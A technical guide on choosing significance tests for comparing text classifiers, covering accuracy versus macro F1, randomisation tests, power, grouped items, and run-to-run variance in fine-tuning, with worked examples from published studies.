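Suppose classifiers A and B differ on 100 items, in that only one of them is right on each. In the rare class, B alone is right on 44 items and A alone on 4. In the common class, A alone is right on 46 and B alone on 6. Each classifier is therefore right alone on 50 items, so the paired binomial test gives a p-value of 1. But B's macro F1 is 5 points higher, and the randomisation test gives a p-value of about 0.002.

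Exactly one of A and C is right on 48 items. In the common class, C alone is right on 32 and A alone on 2. In the rare class, A alone is right on 12 and C alone on 2. The total is 34 to 14 in favour of C, and the binomial p-value is about 0.006. But C's macro F1 is only 0.003 higher than A's, and the randomisation p-value is about 0.8.

The reason is the weight that each metric gives to a changed prediction. For accuracy, every item that only one model gets right moves the gap by 1/2,000, or 0.05 points. For macro F1, as shown earlier, a recovered item raises the F1 of its own class by about (2 − F1)/*D* and that of the wrongly predicted class by about F1/*D*, where *D* is the class's items plus the model's predictions of it. Averaging over the two models and both classes gives these weights:

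| Comparison | Rare item (points of macro F1) | Common item (points of macro F1) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.21 | 0.09 | 2.3 |
| A and C | 0.26 | 0.10 | 2.7 |

B gains a net 40 rare items and loses a net 40 common ones. Its accuracy is unchanged, but the rare items add about 8.6 points to macro F1 and the common ones subtract 3.7. C gains 30 common items and loses 10 rare ones. A rare item counts as much as 2.7 common ones in macro F1, so C's gains and losses almost cancel on that metric.

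The weights also give an approximate p-value without any random swaps. Let *b*ₖ and *c*ₖ be the numbers of items in class *k* that only the new model and only the old model get right, and *w*ₖ the weight of such an item. With two classes and a large test set, the randomisation test is close to

*z* = Σ *w*ₖ(*b*ₖ − *c*ₖ) / √(Σ *w*ₖ²(*b*ₖ + *c*ₖ)).

For A and B, random swaps have a standard deviation of about 1.6 points of macro F1, so the lead of 5 points is about three standard deviations. For A and C, the standard deviation is 1.1 points and the lead is 0.3 points. If all weights are equal, they cancel and *z* becomes (*b* − *c*)/√(*b* + *c*), which is McNemar's test.

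If A and B are equally accurate in the population, as they are in this sample, adding items would not help the binomial test distinguish them. A and C differ slightly in macro F1, but the randomisation test would detect a difference of that size only about 6% of the time on 2,000 items.

### When each metric has the advantage

If the new model wins the same share of discordant items in every class, the test on accuracy is at least as powerful as the test on macro F1, apart from a small loss of power in the exact version. Each discordant item is then equally informative, so equal weights make the best use of the data. Unequal weights let a few items dominate the result, and with the weights for A and B, 100 discordant items would be only about as informative as 86 equally weighted ones.

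The loss can be much larger with many classes. Suppose a rare class contains 10 of 100 discordant items, and each has ten times the weight of any other item. The test on macro F1 then has about as much power as a paired binomial test with 33 discordant items. But if the new model is right on all ten rare items and on half of the other 90, the randomisation test on macro F1 gives the smaller p-value, about 0.002. The binomial test gives about 0.37, because the total is only 55 to 45.

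In tasks with two classes, the weights differ less because a common item mislabelled as rare also lowers the rare class's F1. If the rare class is small, a rare item's weight is about (2 − F1)/F1 times a common item's, where F1 is the rare class's score. This ratio is 3 for an F1 of 0.5 and 1.5 for an F1 of 0.8, however few rare items there are.

Simulations by Hsu and colleagues fit this account. They used a permutation test on the F1 of the positive class to compare an old classifier (50% precision, 80% recall) with a new one (60% precision, 90% recall). The last column shows the power of McNemar's uncorrected test on accuracy under the same conditions, calculated with a large-sample approximation.

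| Test items | Positive items | Power for F1 | Power for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 100 | 85% | 85% |
| 100 | 40 | 45% | 47% |
| 50 | 20 | 25% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 19% | 18% |

The new classifier wins more than half of the discordant items in both classes, so the choice of metric hardly matters. Power depends heavily on the number of positives. A set of 1,000 items with 20 positives gives less power than a set of 50 items with 20 positives.

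Hsu and colleagues suggest that a test on F1 may need fewer items than a test on accuracy when classes are very unequal, because the gap between classifiers is larger in F1. Their example is a study of two screening tests for Down's syndrome in 15,841 pregnancies, 38 of them affected. The F1 scores are 0.894 and 0.065, while the accuracies are 99.9% and 94.6%. They calculate that 1,584 pregnancies would give 98% power to detect the difference in F1 at a significance level of 0.001.

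The example does not support the suggestion. The standard screening test makes 862 errors and the new one makes 9, so the new one is right in nearly every case where they disagree. With the same power and significance level, the formula for accuracy gives about 510 pregnancies, a third of the number for F1. Power depends on the size of a gap relative to its standard error, and the standard error of F1 is large when there are few positives. However, only about one of the 510 pregnancies would be affected, so the test on accuracy would show only that the new screening test raises fewer false alarms.

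### Estimating power for macro F1 by simulation

The gap in accuracy and the share of discordant items are not enough to calculate power for macro F1. Card and colleagues recommend simulating whole test sets, which requires an assumed table of paired results for each class. If A and B behave in the population as they do in the example, the tables are:

| Class | Share of items | Both right | Only A right | Only B right | Both wrong |
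|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 10% | 38% | 2% | 22% | 38% |
| Common | 90% | 95.2% | 2.6% | 0.3% | 1.9% |

The simulation then has four steps:

1. Draw the correct label of each item, with a 10% chance of the rare class.
2. Draw the pair of results for that item from the row for its class, and convert them to predicted labels.
3. Run the randomisation test on macro F1, and note whether it is significant in favour of B.
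4. Repeat this for, say, 1,000 test sets. The share of significant results is the estimated power.

With 1,000 simulated test sets, a power estimate near 80% has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points. For A and B, a large-sample calculation gives a power of about 33% with 500 items, 58% with 1,000 and 87% with 2,000, and a simulation should give similar figures.

Separate confusion matrices for A and B would not be enough to calculate power. Suppose the models have the same hits and false alarms as before but disagree more often, with splits of 64 to 24 for B in the rare class and 66 to 26 for A in the common class. Macro F1 is unchanged for both models, but the power with 2,000 items falls from 87% to about 62%. Researchers who have to guess the tables should therefore try several levels of agreement.

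With more than two classes, each row has to cover every pair of predicted labels. Three classes need 27 probabilities and five classes need 125, too many to guess. The researcher can instead draw items with replacement from a development set, keeping both models' predictions for each item. This preserves the real pattern of errors but assumes that the gap on the development set is the true one. To plan for a smaller gap, the researcher can swap each drawn item's two predictions with a fixed probability before running the test. A probability of 25% roughly halves the gap in macro F1, and 50% removes it on average. At 50%, about 5% of results should be significant, counting both directions, which is a useful check on the code.

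Running thousands of random swaps inside each of 1,000 simulated test sets can be slow. Card and colleagues had this problem with BLEU, a machine translation score that, like macro F1, is not an average over items. They found that swapping many sentences at once changes the score by close to the sum of the changes from swapping each one alone, so they could add up precomputed changes instead of recalculating the score. The same shortcut should work well for macro F1 when every class has many items, but it should be less accurate when a class has only a handful, because each swap then noticeably changes the effect of the next.

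## When each test is appropriate

A team should choose the metric that fits its question, then the test that fits the metric. If the team wants to know how many texts a classifier will label wrongly in use, and all errors are about equally serious, the metric is accuracy and the test is the paired binomial test. If the team wants to know how well the classifier handles each class, with rare classes counting as much as common ones, the metric is macro F1 and the test is a randomisation test on the predicted labels.

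Both tests can be appropriate for the same task. Ali and colleagues, whose models choose a medical specialty for each patient, report accuracy and macro F1 but test only accuracy. Testing accuracy suits a hospital that wants to misdirect as few patients as possible. A hospital that worries about patients who need one of the rarer specialties should test macro F1.

| What "better" means | Metric | Test |
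|---|---|---|
| Fewer wrong labels, all equally costly | Accuracy | Paired binomial |
| Better results averaged over classes, rare or common | Macro F1 | Randomisation, swapping predicted labels |
| Finding more items of one class | Recall of that class | Paired binomial on that class's items |
| Lower total cost when some errors are worse | Mean cost per item | Randomisation, swapping item costs |

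Comparing classifiers by accuracy also requires the class shares in the test set to match those in the data the classifiers will be used on. Abidalkareem, Ibrahim and Zhuang (2026), in *Diffusion-augmented contrastive learning for diabetic retinopathy severity classification*, use two collections of eye photographs, in which 49.3% and 73.5% of the photographs show no sign of the disease. Suppose model X is right on 98% of healthy eyes and 70% of diseased ones, and model Y on 90% and 80%. Y is more accurate on the first collection (84.9% to 83.8%) and X on the second (90.6% to 87.4%). A larger test set with the wrong class shares would only make the wrong ranking more significant. The researcher can instead weight the items to match the shares in use and run a randomisation test on the weighted accuracy. Switching to macro F1 does not solve the problem, because precision also depends on class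 shares.

### Hard cases

**Very rare classes.** The smaller collection has 3,662 photographs, of which 193 show severe disease. A random tenth of the collection would contain about 19 photographs of severe disease. If a model's F1 for that class is 0.6, correctly classifying one more of them raises it by about 3.6 points and raises macro F1 over the five classes by at least 0.7 points. Macro F1 may still be the right metric, but a test on so few items can detect only large differences. The researcher can collect more items of the rare class, merge it with a similar class, or test recall on that class alone. The recall test needs at least six discordant items to give a significant result. Adding rare items to the test set changes precision, so the researcher must weight them back to their real share when calculating F1.

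**Unequal error weights.** Suppose missing an offensive tweet is five times as bad as flagging an inoffensive one. Model A from the first section misses 80 offensive tweets and raises 92 false alarms, for a total weighted error of 492. The version of B that flags fewer tweets misses 110 and raises 45, for a total of 595. It is 2 points more accurate than A and has almost the same macro F1, but its weighted error is 21% higher. A randomisation test on the weighted errors for each tweet gives a p-value of about 0.001 or lower, in favour of A. B has the lower weighted error if a miss is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a false alarm.

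An error can also be more serious when the true and predicted classes are further apart. Abidalkareem and colleagues use quadratic weighted kappa as their main metric, which penalises an error by the square of the distance between the true and predicted grades. Neither quadratic weighted kappa nor macro F1 is an average of item scores, and they test both with a paired bootstrap.

If a text can have several labels, the paired binomial test can compare how often each model gets the whole set right. For macro F1 over the labels, each swap should exchange the two models' complete sets of labels for a text, because errors on the same text tend to occur together. *Beyond Exact Match* (2026), on extracting product attributes, is inconsistent about this. Its permutation test swaps individual predictions, which assumes that errors on the same product are independent, while its confidence intervals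 avoid that assumption by resampling whole products.

*Not All Forgetting Is Equal* (2026) could not run McNemar's test on one of its image collections because an earlier pipeline had saved only overall scores, not individual predictions. If the baseline model is still available, the best solution is to run it again.

Otherwise, an unpaired comparison is possible if a score and a standard error are reported for both classifiers. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of the difference as √(SE_A² + SE_B²). For macro F1, the baseline's standard error can be calculated from its confusion matrix alone, using the large-sample formula given earlier. Ignoring the pairing can lose a lot of information. For A and the version of B that finds more offensive tweets, the unpaired p-value is 0.20, compared with 0.04 for the randomisation test.

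### Published advice on choosing a test

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Testing Statistical Significance in Natural Language Processing* (Dror et al., 2018) gives a decision tree for choosing a test. It recommends a parametric test, such as the t test, if the test statistic has a known distribution, and a randomisation test or the bootstrap if not. For data sets too large to resample, it recommends tests that need no resampling, such as McNemar's. The paper also found that, of 180 experimental papers at a leading conference in 2017, only 63 reported significance, and 21 of those did not name the test.

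The tree needs two changes for text classifiers. A test on accuracy loses nothing by only counting wins, because labels are simply right or wrong and all differences have the same size. Dror and colleagues' concern that such tests are less powerful because they ignore the size of each difference therefore doesn't apply. For macro F1, switching to McNemar's test on a large data set would test accuracy instead. The switch is also rarely necessary, because a computer can usually run 10,000 random swaps on several thousand labels in seconds or minutes.

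The companion table in *Recommended Statistical Significance Tests for NLP Tasks* (Dror and Reichart, 2018) correctly lists only the bootstrap and permutation tests for F-scores. Its entry for McNemar's test is misleading because it describes a table of one model's true and false positives and negatives. On that table, the test would show whether the model predicts the positive class as often as it occurs. Comparing two models requires the table of paired results from the first section.

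Other guides base the choice of test on the distribution of the data. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends non-parametric tests by default and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for paired data. When items are scored right or wrong, all those that only one classifier gets right have the same rank, so this test, like the binomial test, just counts how many of them each classifier gets right. The toolkit *NLPStatTest* uses the data to select either the mean or the median as the statistic to test. The median difference between two classifiers' right-or-wrong scores is zero unless one classifier alone is right on at least half the items, so testing the median would be useless here.

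### Objections to relying on p-values

Sadeqi Azer and colleagues argue that researchers should decide what they want to claim before choosing a test, because a p-value supports only a narrow kind of claim. It doesn't show how much better one classifier is than another, and it encourages a yes-or-no verdict. It can provide evidence against the null hypothesis but not for it. It also depends on when the researcher planned to stop collecting data. Yet 57% of respondents in their survey took "significantly improves" in an abstract to imply a notable improvement.

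Confidence intervals resolve the first objection and part of the second. If the interval for a lead lies entirely above 1 point, the data support a lead of at least 1 point. If it lies between −1 and +1, the data support treating the models as equal for practical purposes. Sadeqi Azer and colleagues recommend an interval when the claim is about a notable margin, but they found intervals in only 6 of 439 conference papers from 2018 and p-values in 73.

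Their example suggests that the choice between Bayesian and frequentist statistics can matter less than reporting an interval at all. For the two question-answering systems in the first section, the Bayesian 95% interval for the lead runs from 0.9 to 6.1 points, and so does the 95% confidence interval calculated with the usual multiplier of 1.96. Neither establishes a lead of 1 point. Their reported confidence interval, from 1.4 to 5.7, seems to establish one only because they used a multiplier of 1.645, which gives a 90% interval.

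Confidence intervals, like p-values, depend on the stopping plan and do not give the probability that one model is better. Calculating that probability requires a Bayesian analysis.

A minimum lead in percentage points, chosen in advance, is more helpful than a standardised effect size and easier to interpret. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) calls one configuration materially better than another only if the interval for the difference excludes zero and Cohen's d_z, the mean difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences, is at least 0.2. With the study's 40 cases, an interval that excludes zero already implies a d_z of about 0.3, so the second condition adds almost nothing. For two classifiers, d_z also depends on the share of discordant items. A lead of 2 percentage points has a d_z of 0.06 if that share is 10% and 0.09 if it is 5%, although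 the benefit to users is the same.

### A fact-checking study with missing answers

In *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, Aarnes and Setty (2026) fine-tuned language models to judge whether evidence supports numerical claims. The training data included claims with altered numbers. Their Spanish test set has 16,460 items, and 95.8% of them are false, so a program that always answers "false" would have that accuracy. The base model (96.4%) and the fine-tuned model (97.4%) hardly improve on it.

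Macro F1 changes much more, from 0.769 to 0.853. Nearly all the gain comes from the true claims, whose F1 rises from 0.556 to 0.720. Since a fact-checker has to recognise true claims as well as false ones, macro F1 is the better main metric here.

But these two macro F1 scores come from different sets of items. The base model gave a readable verdict on only 9,090 items, 2.8% of them true, while the fine-tuned model answered all 16,460, 4.2% of them true. If recall and the false positive rate stay the same, F1 for a rare class rises as the class becomes more common. At the same rates, the base model would score about 0.81 on a set with 4.2% true items, which would remove about half the gain.

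On the 9,090 items that both models answered, the fine-tuned model is right 98.8% of the time, which means about 112 errors. Its macro F1 on those items must be between 0.853 and 0.906, regardless of how the errors divide between the classes, so it leads by at least 8.4 points of macro F1.

On a second test set, AVeriTeC, the result of the comparison depends on how unreadable answers are scored. The base model gave no readable verdict on 281 of the 750 items, while the fine-tuned model answered all 750.

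| Treatment of unreadable answers | Base model | Fine-tuned model | Difference (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out of the base model's score only | 95.3% | 93.2% | −2.1 | not paired |
| Only the 469 items both models answered | 95.3% | 94.2% | −1.1 | 0.51 |
| Counted as errors | 59.6% | 93.2% | +33.6 | 4 × 10⁻⁵⁷ |

The first row is the least useful because it compares scores on different items. The second suits a service that passes unanswered claims to a person, provided that it also reports how many claims went unanswered. The third suits a service that must return a verdict automatically. Aarnes and Setty report all three and conclude that fine-tuning improved coverage (the share of items with a readable verdict) but not accuracy. This is reasonable, though the interval for the second row (−3.6 to +1.5 points) does not rule out a real loss of accuracy.

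Unreadable answers can also result more from the scoring program than from the model. When Aarnes and Setty used a different prompt on their English test set, their strict program rejected 58.3% of the outputs, but 96.8% of those rejected outputs contained a valid verdict. A more lenient program cut the failure rate to 1.9%. Researchers should fix such formatting problems and decide how to count the remaining failures before they compare scores.

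### Items that belong together

Both tests assume that the items are independent. Dror and colleagues say this is rarely true in language processing, because many test sets contain sentences from the same article or author. They leave the problem open, but workable remedies exist when the researcher knows which items are related.

Miller shows how much grouped questions can increase the standard error of a single model's score. On DROP, a benchmark with many questions about each passage, the standard error is 3.05 times as large when the calculation accounts for the groups, so the roughly 9,600 questions are about as informative as 1,000 independent ones. The ratio is 1.88 on MGSM, which repeats the same maths questions in several languages, and only 1.10 on the reading test RACE-H. Grouping can have a smaller effect on the standard error of the difference between two models' scores, since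 a hard passage lowers both scores.

A randomisation test can account for dependence between items in the same group by swapping whole groups instead of single items. Suppose two models label sentences from eight articles, and the new model labels 6, 5, 4, 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2 more sentences correctly than the other. It leads by 15 in total, with 25 sentences that only it labels correctly and 10 that only the other does. The paired binomial test treats these 35 discordant sentences as independent and gives a p-value of 0.017. If whole articles are swapped instead, only the seven with a nonzero difference affect the total, so there are 2⁷ = 128 arrangements to consider. A lead of at least 15 in either direction occurs in 20 of them, giving a p-value of 0.16. Swapping whole articles also works for macro F1.

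For a confidence interval, the researcher resamples whole groups with replacement. *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* (2026) does this with search queries that share a document, because an ordinary bootstrap would overstate the sample size about threefold. With accuracy, Miller's formula gives a standard error without resampling. The researcher subtracts the mean difference from each item's difference, adds up the results within each group and squares each group's total. The standard error is the square root of the sum of these squares, divided by the number of items.

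Aarnes and Setty's McNemar tests treat every item as independent, although their Spanish items are versions of 2,633 claims, with at most nine versions of each. Allowing for the groups can shrink a test statistic by at most a factor of √9 = 3. The fine-tuned model's lead on the shared items is about 13 standard errors, so it remains significant even in the worst case. The grouping could matter for a smaller difference on 6,175 English items from 879 claims, where a model trained on two data sets beats a model trained on one of them by 78 to 36 discordant items (p = 0.0001). If the models tend to get all versions of a claim right or wrong together, this difference might not be significant. A randomisation test that swaps the models' predictions for all versions of a claim together would show whether it is.

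Pooling repeated runs can create the same problem. *Do LLMs Reliably Identify Correct Information Units in Aphasic Discourse?* (2026) runs McNemar's test on word-level predictions pooled over five seeds to increase power. If the runs label the same words, each word counts five times. A split of 12 to 6 (p = 0.24) could become 60 to 30 (p = 0.002). The study of VAT decisions avoids this by averaging the five repeats for each case before swapping.

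How to group items for resampling depends on what the result should apply to. *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (2026) reports that when effects vary between classes, intervals from resampling items rejected the null hypothesis 38% to 46% of the time at a nominal 5% level. Resampling whole classes reduced this to 5.5% with 49 or more classes, but only to about 9% or 10% with 8 to 20. Resampling classes makes sense if they represent a wider range of possible classes. A team that will only separate offensive from inoffensive tweets does not need to do this, but may need to group tweets by author or conversation.

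### Choosing one metric before the test

Dror and colleagues counted an average of 2.34 metrics per paper at the 2017 conference. If a researcher tests both accuracy and macro F1 and reports whichever p-value is smaller, two interchangeable models have two chances to look different. With independent tests at the 5% level, the false positive rate would be 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%. The two tests use many of the same discordant items, so the actual increase is smaller. For discordant items and weights like those of A and B in the previous section's example, a large-sample calculation gives a rate of about 7%. If a few items in a rare class dominate macro F1, the two test results are less correlated and the rate can reach about 9%.

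Naming a primary metric in advance keeps the false-positive rate at 5%, because only one test decides the main claim. The researcher should also settle the formula for macro F1, the list of classes, the treatment of unreadable answers and the grouping of items beforehand, since leaving any of them open would also allow a choice between results. The researcher can report the other metrics, with intervals, as additional information.

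The test has to match the primary metric. The study of aphasic speech uses F1 as its primary metric because the classes are unequal, but then compares models with McNemar's test, which ignores the difference between classes. The p-values therefore don't apply to the study's F1 scores.

Slides by the research group TALEP (2021) summarise different advice from Søgaard and colleagues: report significance on all data sets and all metrics. Researchers who do this can still name a primary metric, and readers can see any conflicting results. Claiming success if any one of the tests is significant raises the false positive rate. If either metric may support the claim, testing each at 0.025 keeps the overall rate at or below 5%. To claim that the new model is better on both metrics, both tests must be significant at 0.05 in its favour. This needs no correction, and the p-value to report is the larger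 of the two.

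## Variation between fine-tuning runs

A paired binomial or randomisation test on two checkpoints can support a choice between them, but not a claim about their training recipes. When a randomisation test swaps related items as a group, a claim about recipes requires treating all of a checkpoint's predictions as one group, because they come from one training run. With one checkpoint per recipe, there are then only two arrangements, the observed one and the one with the checkpoints' predictions swapped. Both give a gap of the same size, so the p-value is 1 however large the gap or the test set. Evidence about recipes has to come from repeated training or from an outside estimate of how much runs differ.

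### What changes from run to run

Fine-tuning adjusts the weights after each small batch of examples, so a different data order leads to different final weights. A classifier also needs a new output layer, whose weights start at random values. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains small added matrices instead of the original weights, and some of the added weights also start at random values. Many recipes use dropout, which switches off a random part of the network at each training step.

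The seed controls these choices, but hardware adds variation of its own. Graphics processors (GPUs) add up many numbers in parallel, and the order of addition slightly affects the rounding. *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks* (2025) lists GPU optimisation among the sources of randomness beyond the seed. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, confirmed an earlier finding that changing even one bit of the starting weights can cause as much variation as a new seed, although this depended on the length of training. Using the same seed for every experiment therefore doesn't remove the variation, and at best makes one arbitrary outcome repeatable.

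### Two runs of the same recipe

Suppose a team trains one recipe twice with different seeds. Underlying accuracy (accuracy on the whole population) varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the two runs are discordant on 10% of items. How often will a paired test at the 5% level find a significant difference between them?

The observed gap varies partly because the runs' underlying accuracies differ. The difference between two independent draws, each with a standard deviation of 1 point, has a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41 points. The gap also depends on which items are sampled, which adds the standard error of a paired difference, about √(0.10/*n*). This is 1.0 point with 1,000 items and 0.32 points with 10,000.

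With 1,000 items, the gap has a total standard deviation of √(2 + 1) = 1.73 points, where 2 is the variance from fine-tuning runs and 1 is the variance from sampling items. The test accounts only for the sampling of items, so it gives a significant result whenever the gap exceeds 1.96 × 1.0 points in either direction. This threshold is 1.13 total standard deviations, and a normal variable with mean zero is at least that far from zero 26% of the time. With 10,000 items, the threshold falls to 0.62 points, but the total standard deviation falls only to √(2 + 0.1) = 1.45 points. The threshold is then 0.43 total standard deviations, and 67% of comparisons are significant.

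In general, if σ is the standard deviation of underlying accuracy and *d* the share of discordant items, the share of significant results is

2 × [1 − Φ(1.96 / √(1 + 2σ²*n*/*d*))],

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. As *n* grows, this share approaches 100%.

These results are mostly correct about the checkpoints. Two runs rarely have exactly the same underlying accuracy, and a larger test set makes it easier to detect which one is better. But the difference cannot be attributed to the recipe, which here is the same for both. The randomisation test on macro F1 has the same problem, since the underlying macro F1 also varies between runs.

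The variation can be much smaller or larger than 1 point. Jordan estimated the underlying standard deviation for fine-tuned versions of BERT, and found 0.21 points for the base size and 2.08 for the large one. With 10% discordant items, the formula gives these shares of significant results between two runs of one recipe:

| Underlying standard deviation | 1,000 items | 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|
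| 0.21 points | 6% | 15% |
| 1 point | 26% | 67% |
| 2.08 points | 53% | 83% |

### Luck with the test items

The standard deviation of test-set scores between runs was 0.80 points for BERT-base and 2.24 for BERT-large, higher than that of the runs' underlying accuracy in the population. Even runs that are equally accurate in the population make different errors, so one will score higher on a finite test set by chance.

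Jordan gives a formula for how much test accuracy varies between runs by chance. If a share ε of all runs gets a particular item wrong, and errors on different items are independent, the variance is the sum of ε(1 − ε) over the items, divided by *n*², where *n* is the number of test items. Two runs are discordant on an item with probability 2ε(1 − ε), so the formula simplifies to *d*/(2*n*), where *d* is the expected share of discordant items. With 1,000 items and 10% of them discordant, the scores of runs with the same underlying accuracy would have a standard deviation of 0.7 points. To estimate the variance in underlying accuracy, a researcher can subtract *d*/(2*n*) from the observed variance.

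Jordan checked the idea on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, by training 60,000 networks with the same settings. The formula predicted a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the observed one was 0.149. The quarter of runs that scored best on one half of the test set averaged only 0.02 points above the mean on the other half, so a lucky seed gave almost no advantage on new data.

### Early studies of BERT

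Researchers knew soon after BERT appeared that fine-tuning it could be unstable. In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT-large 2,100 times across four tasks. They changed only the data order and the initial weights of the new output layer, which holds 0.0006% of the model's weights. They ran every combination of 25 data orders and 25 initialisations on each of three small tasks, and of 15 data orders and 15 initialisations on a larger one.

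On RTE, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy had a standard deviation of 6.9 points across fine-tuning runs. On SST, a larger task with 67,000 training sentences labelled by sentiment, it was 0.28 points. Data order and initialisation contributed about equally to the variation. Part of the spread on the small tasks came from runs that diverged during training and ended up almost always predicting the most frequent label.

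Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020) investigated these failures in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, using 25 seeds per setting. In failed runs, the gradients, which determine how each weight changes during training, had almost vanished in the lower layers, so those layers hardly learned. Many more runs failed with only 1,000 training examples, but training for as many steps as on the full data nearly restored the original spread between runs, so the small training set was not the direct cause.

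One proposed remedy for variation between fine-tuning runs is to train for 20 passes through the data instead of 3 and restore an optimiser correction that keeps the first steps small.

| Task and metric | Default: mean (standard deviation) | Longer training: mean (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| RTE, accuracy | 50.9 (4.5) | 67.3 (2.7) |
| MRPC, F1 | 84.0 (3.9) | 90.3 (0.8) |
| CoLA, Matthews correlation × 100 | 45.6 (25.6) | 62.1 (1.8) |

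A standard deviation can mislead when runs fail. On RTE, the default result has a standard deviation of only 4.5 points because most runs cluster near 53%, the accuracy of always choosing the more common label. Some of the remaining standard deviation of 2.7 points is probably due to chance in which items were sampled, since the development set has only 278. If two runs are discordant on 20% of them, this chance alone gives a standard deviation of 1.9 points, and the underlying standard deviation is also about 1.9 points.

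### Thirteen tasks with five seeds

More recent work finds the same contrast between stable and unstable tasks. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large with five seeds on each of 13 tasks from the GLUE and SuperGLUE benchmarks. They report the spread of scores and how often two runs give the same prediction. (They call the spread a variance, but their formula takes the square root, so the figures are standard deviations.)

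| Task | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation (points) | Items on which two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| QQP | 92.0% | 0.07 | 4% |
| QNLI | 94.5% | 0.16 | 3% |
| BoolQ | 85.1% | 0.24 | 5% |
| WiC | 68.4% | 2.83 | 21% |
| COPA | 73.2% | 12.83 | 32% |
| RTE (SuperGLUE version) | 69.6% | 18.22 | 28% |

QNLI has about 5,460 development items, so equally accurate runs that disagree on 3.2% of them would have scores with a standard deviation of 0.17 points. The observed standard deviation is 0.16, so there is no sign that the runs differed in accuracy by more than chance. On RTE, the spread probably comes from failed runs. Two runs at 47%, the accuracy from always choosing the rarer label, and three at 84.5% would give almost exactly the reported mean and standard deviation. The GLUE version of the same task averaged 84.0%, close to the 84.5% assumed here for the successful runs.

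Zhou and colleagues found no seed that was best across tasks, and only a weak correlation (−0.25) between the size of the training set and the spread of scores. They also argue that runs with similar scores can make quite different predictions. As evidence, they report that two runs on MRPC were both right on only 52% of items. That figure cannot be correct, because two runs with an average accuracy of 90.3% must both be right on at least 80.7% of items.

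### Run-to-run noise against test-set noise

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned large models to reason in Greek. They compared several training recipes with one run each, then trained with one recipe three times, changing only the seed. The three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on 1,000 items, a range of 7.7 points and a standard deviation of 4.4. Almost every accuracy difference they had interpreted was smaller than this range, and they withdrew five conclusions.

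The reported sampling error for a test set this size is ±3.4 points. If that is a 95% margin, the standard error is about 1.7 points, and the standard deviation between runs is roughly two and a half times as large. The difference between two runs of the recipe then has a standard deviation of about 6 points.

The low score looks more like an occasional failure than ordinary variation. That run left out the requested answer line on 41% of items, compared with 10% and 3% in the other two, and scored about 20 points lower on logic questions. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate that detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, with 90% power would take about 11 seeds per recipe, and detecting an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40. These numbers are very uncertain. With only three runs, the 95% interval for the standard deviation is 2.3 to 27.7 points. The required number of seeds grows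 with the square of the standard deviation, so the estimate of 11 could be anything from 3 to about 400.

One accuracy difference, of 6.9 points between types of recipe, did hold across 15 independently trained models (permutation p = 0.0008).

### When some runs fail

In *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification*, Yousefiramandi and Cooney (2026) compared two ways of turning a language model into a patent classifier. One adds an output layer that chooses the class, and the other trains the model to write the class name. They trained each with four seeds on two data sets and counted a run as failed if its F1 was below 0.5.

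| Data set | Output layer: runs that converged | Written label: runs that converged | McNemar p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 classes, one per patent | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0.24 |
| 14 classes, several per patent | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0.51 |

The reported averages exclude failed runs, and McNemar's test was run on seed 1 only. The p-values therefore apply to a comparison between two successful checkpoints. They do not apply to someone who plans to train once with the first recipe on the 14-class data, where three of four runs failed. Even if each failed run had scored just under 0.5, the average over the four runs would be below 0.6, while the other recipe scores about 0.85.

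The failure rate is uncertain too. Over both data sets, 4 of 8 runs converged with the output layer and 8 of 8 with written labels (two-tailed Fisher's exact test, p = 0.08). In another experiment by Yousefiramandi and Cooney, apparently with the same settings, all four runs on the 14-class data converged. Results also varied between runs with the same seed. On the 14-class data, seed 1 scored 0.785 in the original experiment and 0.858 when they retrained the model to collect predictions.

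If a fine-tuning recipe sometimes fails, a paper should report the failure rate next to the average of the successful runs. Excluding failures is reasonable if a user would notice a failed run on development data and start again, provided that the comparison includes the compute used for the extra runs.

### Several seeds and a t-test

The simplest remedy is to train each recipe several times, calculate accuracy or macro F1 for every run, and treat each run's score as one observation. Welch's t-test, which allows the two recipes to vary by different amounts, divides the difference in means by its standard error:

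*t* = (mean of B − mean of A) / √(*s*_A²/*m*_A + *s*_B²/*m*_B),

where *m* is the number of runs and *s* the standard deviation of their scores. The test assumes that runs are independent and their scores roughly normal. A mixture of successful and failed runs is far from normal.

The next table shows the smallest difference that the test detects with 80% power if the underlying standard deviation is 1 point and two runs are discordant on 10% of items.

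| Runs per recipe | 1,000 items (points) | 10,000 items (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 1.1 | 0.9 |

Increasing the number of runs from three to five helps more than collecting ten times as many test items. In *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, Knopov and Shvai (2026) explain that the variance of a run's score comes partly from the seed and partly from the test items, and that a larger test set reduces only the part from the items.

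Three runs per method are enough to detect a difference that is large compared with the spread between runs. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) compares ways of training language models from scratch, with three seeds each. With so few runs, a 95% interval for one method's mean extends 4.30 standard errors in each direction, instead of the usual 1.96. The new method still had a significantly lower prediction error than the standard one (one-tailed p = 0.0004), because runs of the same method differed so little.

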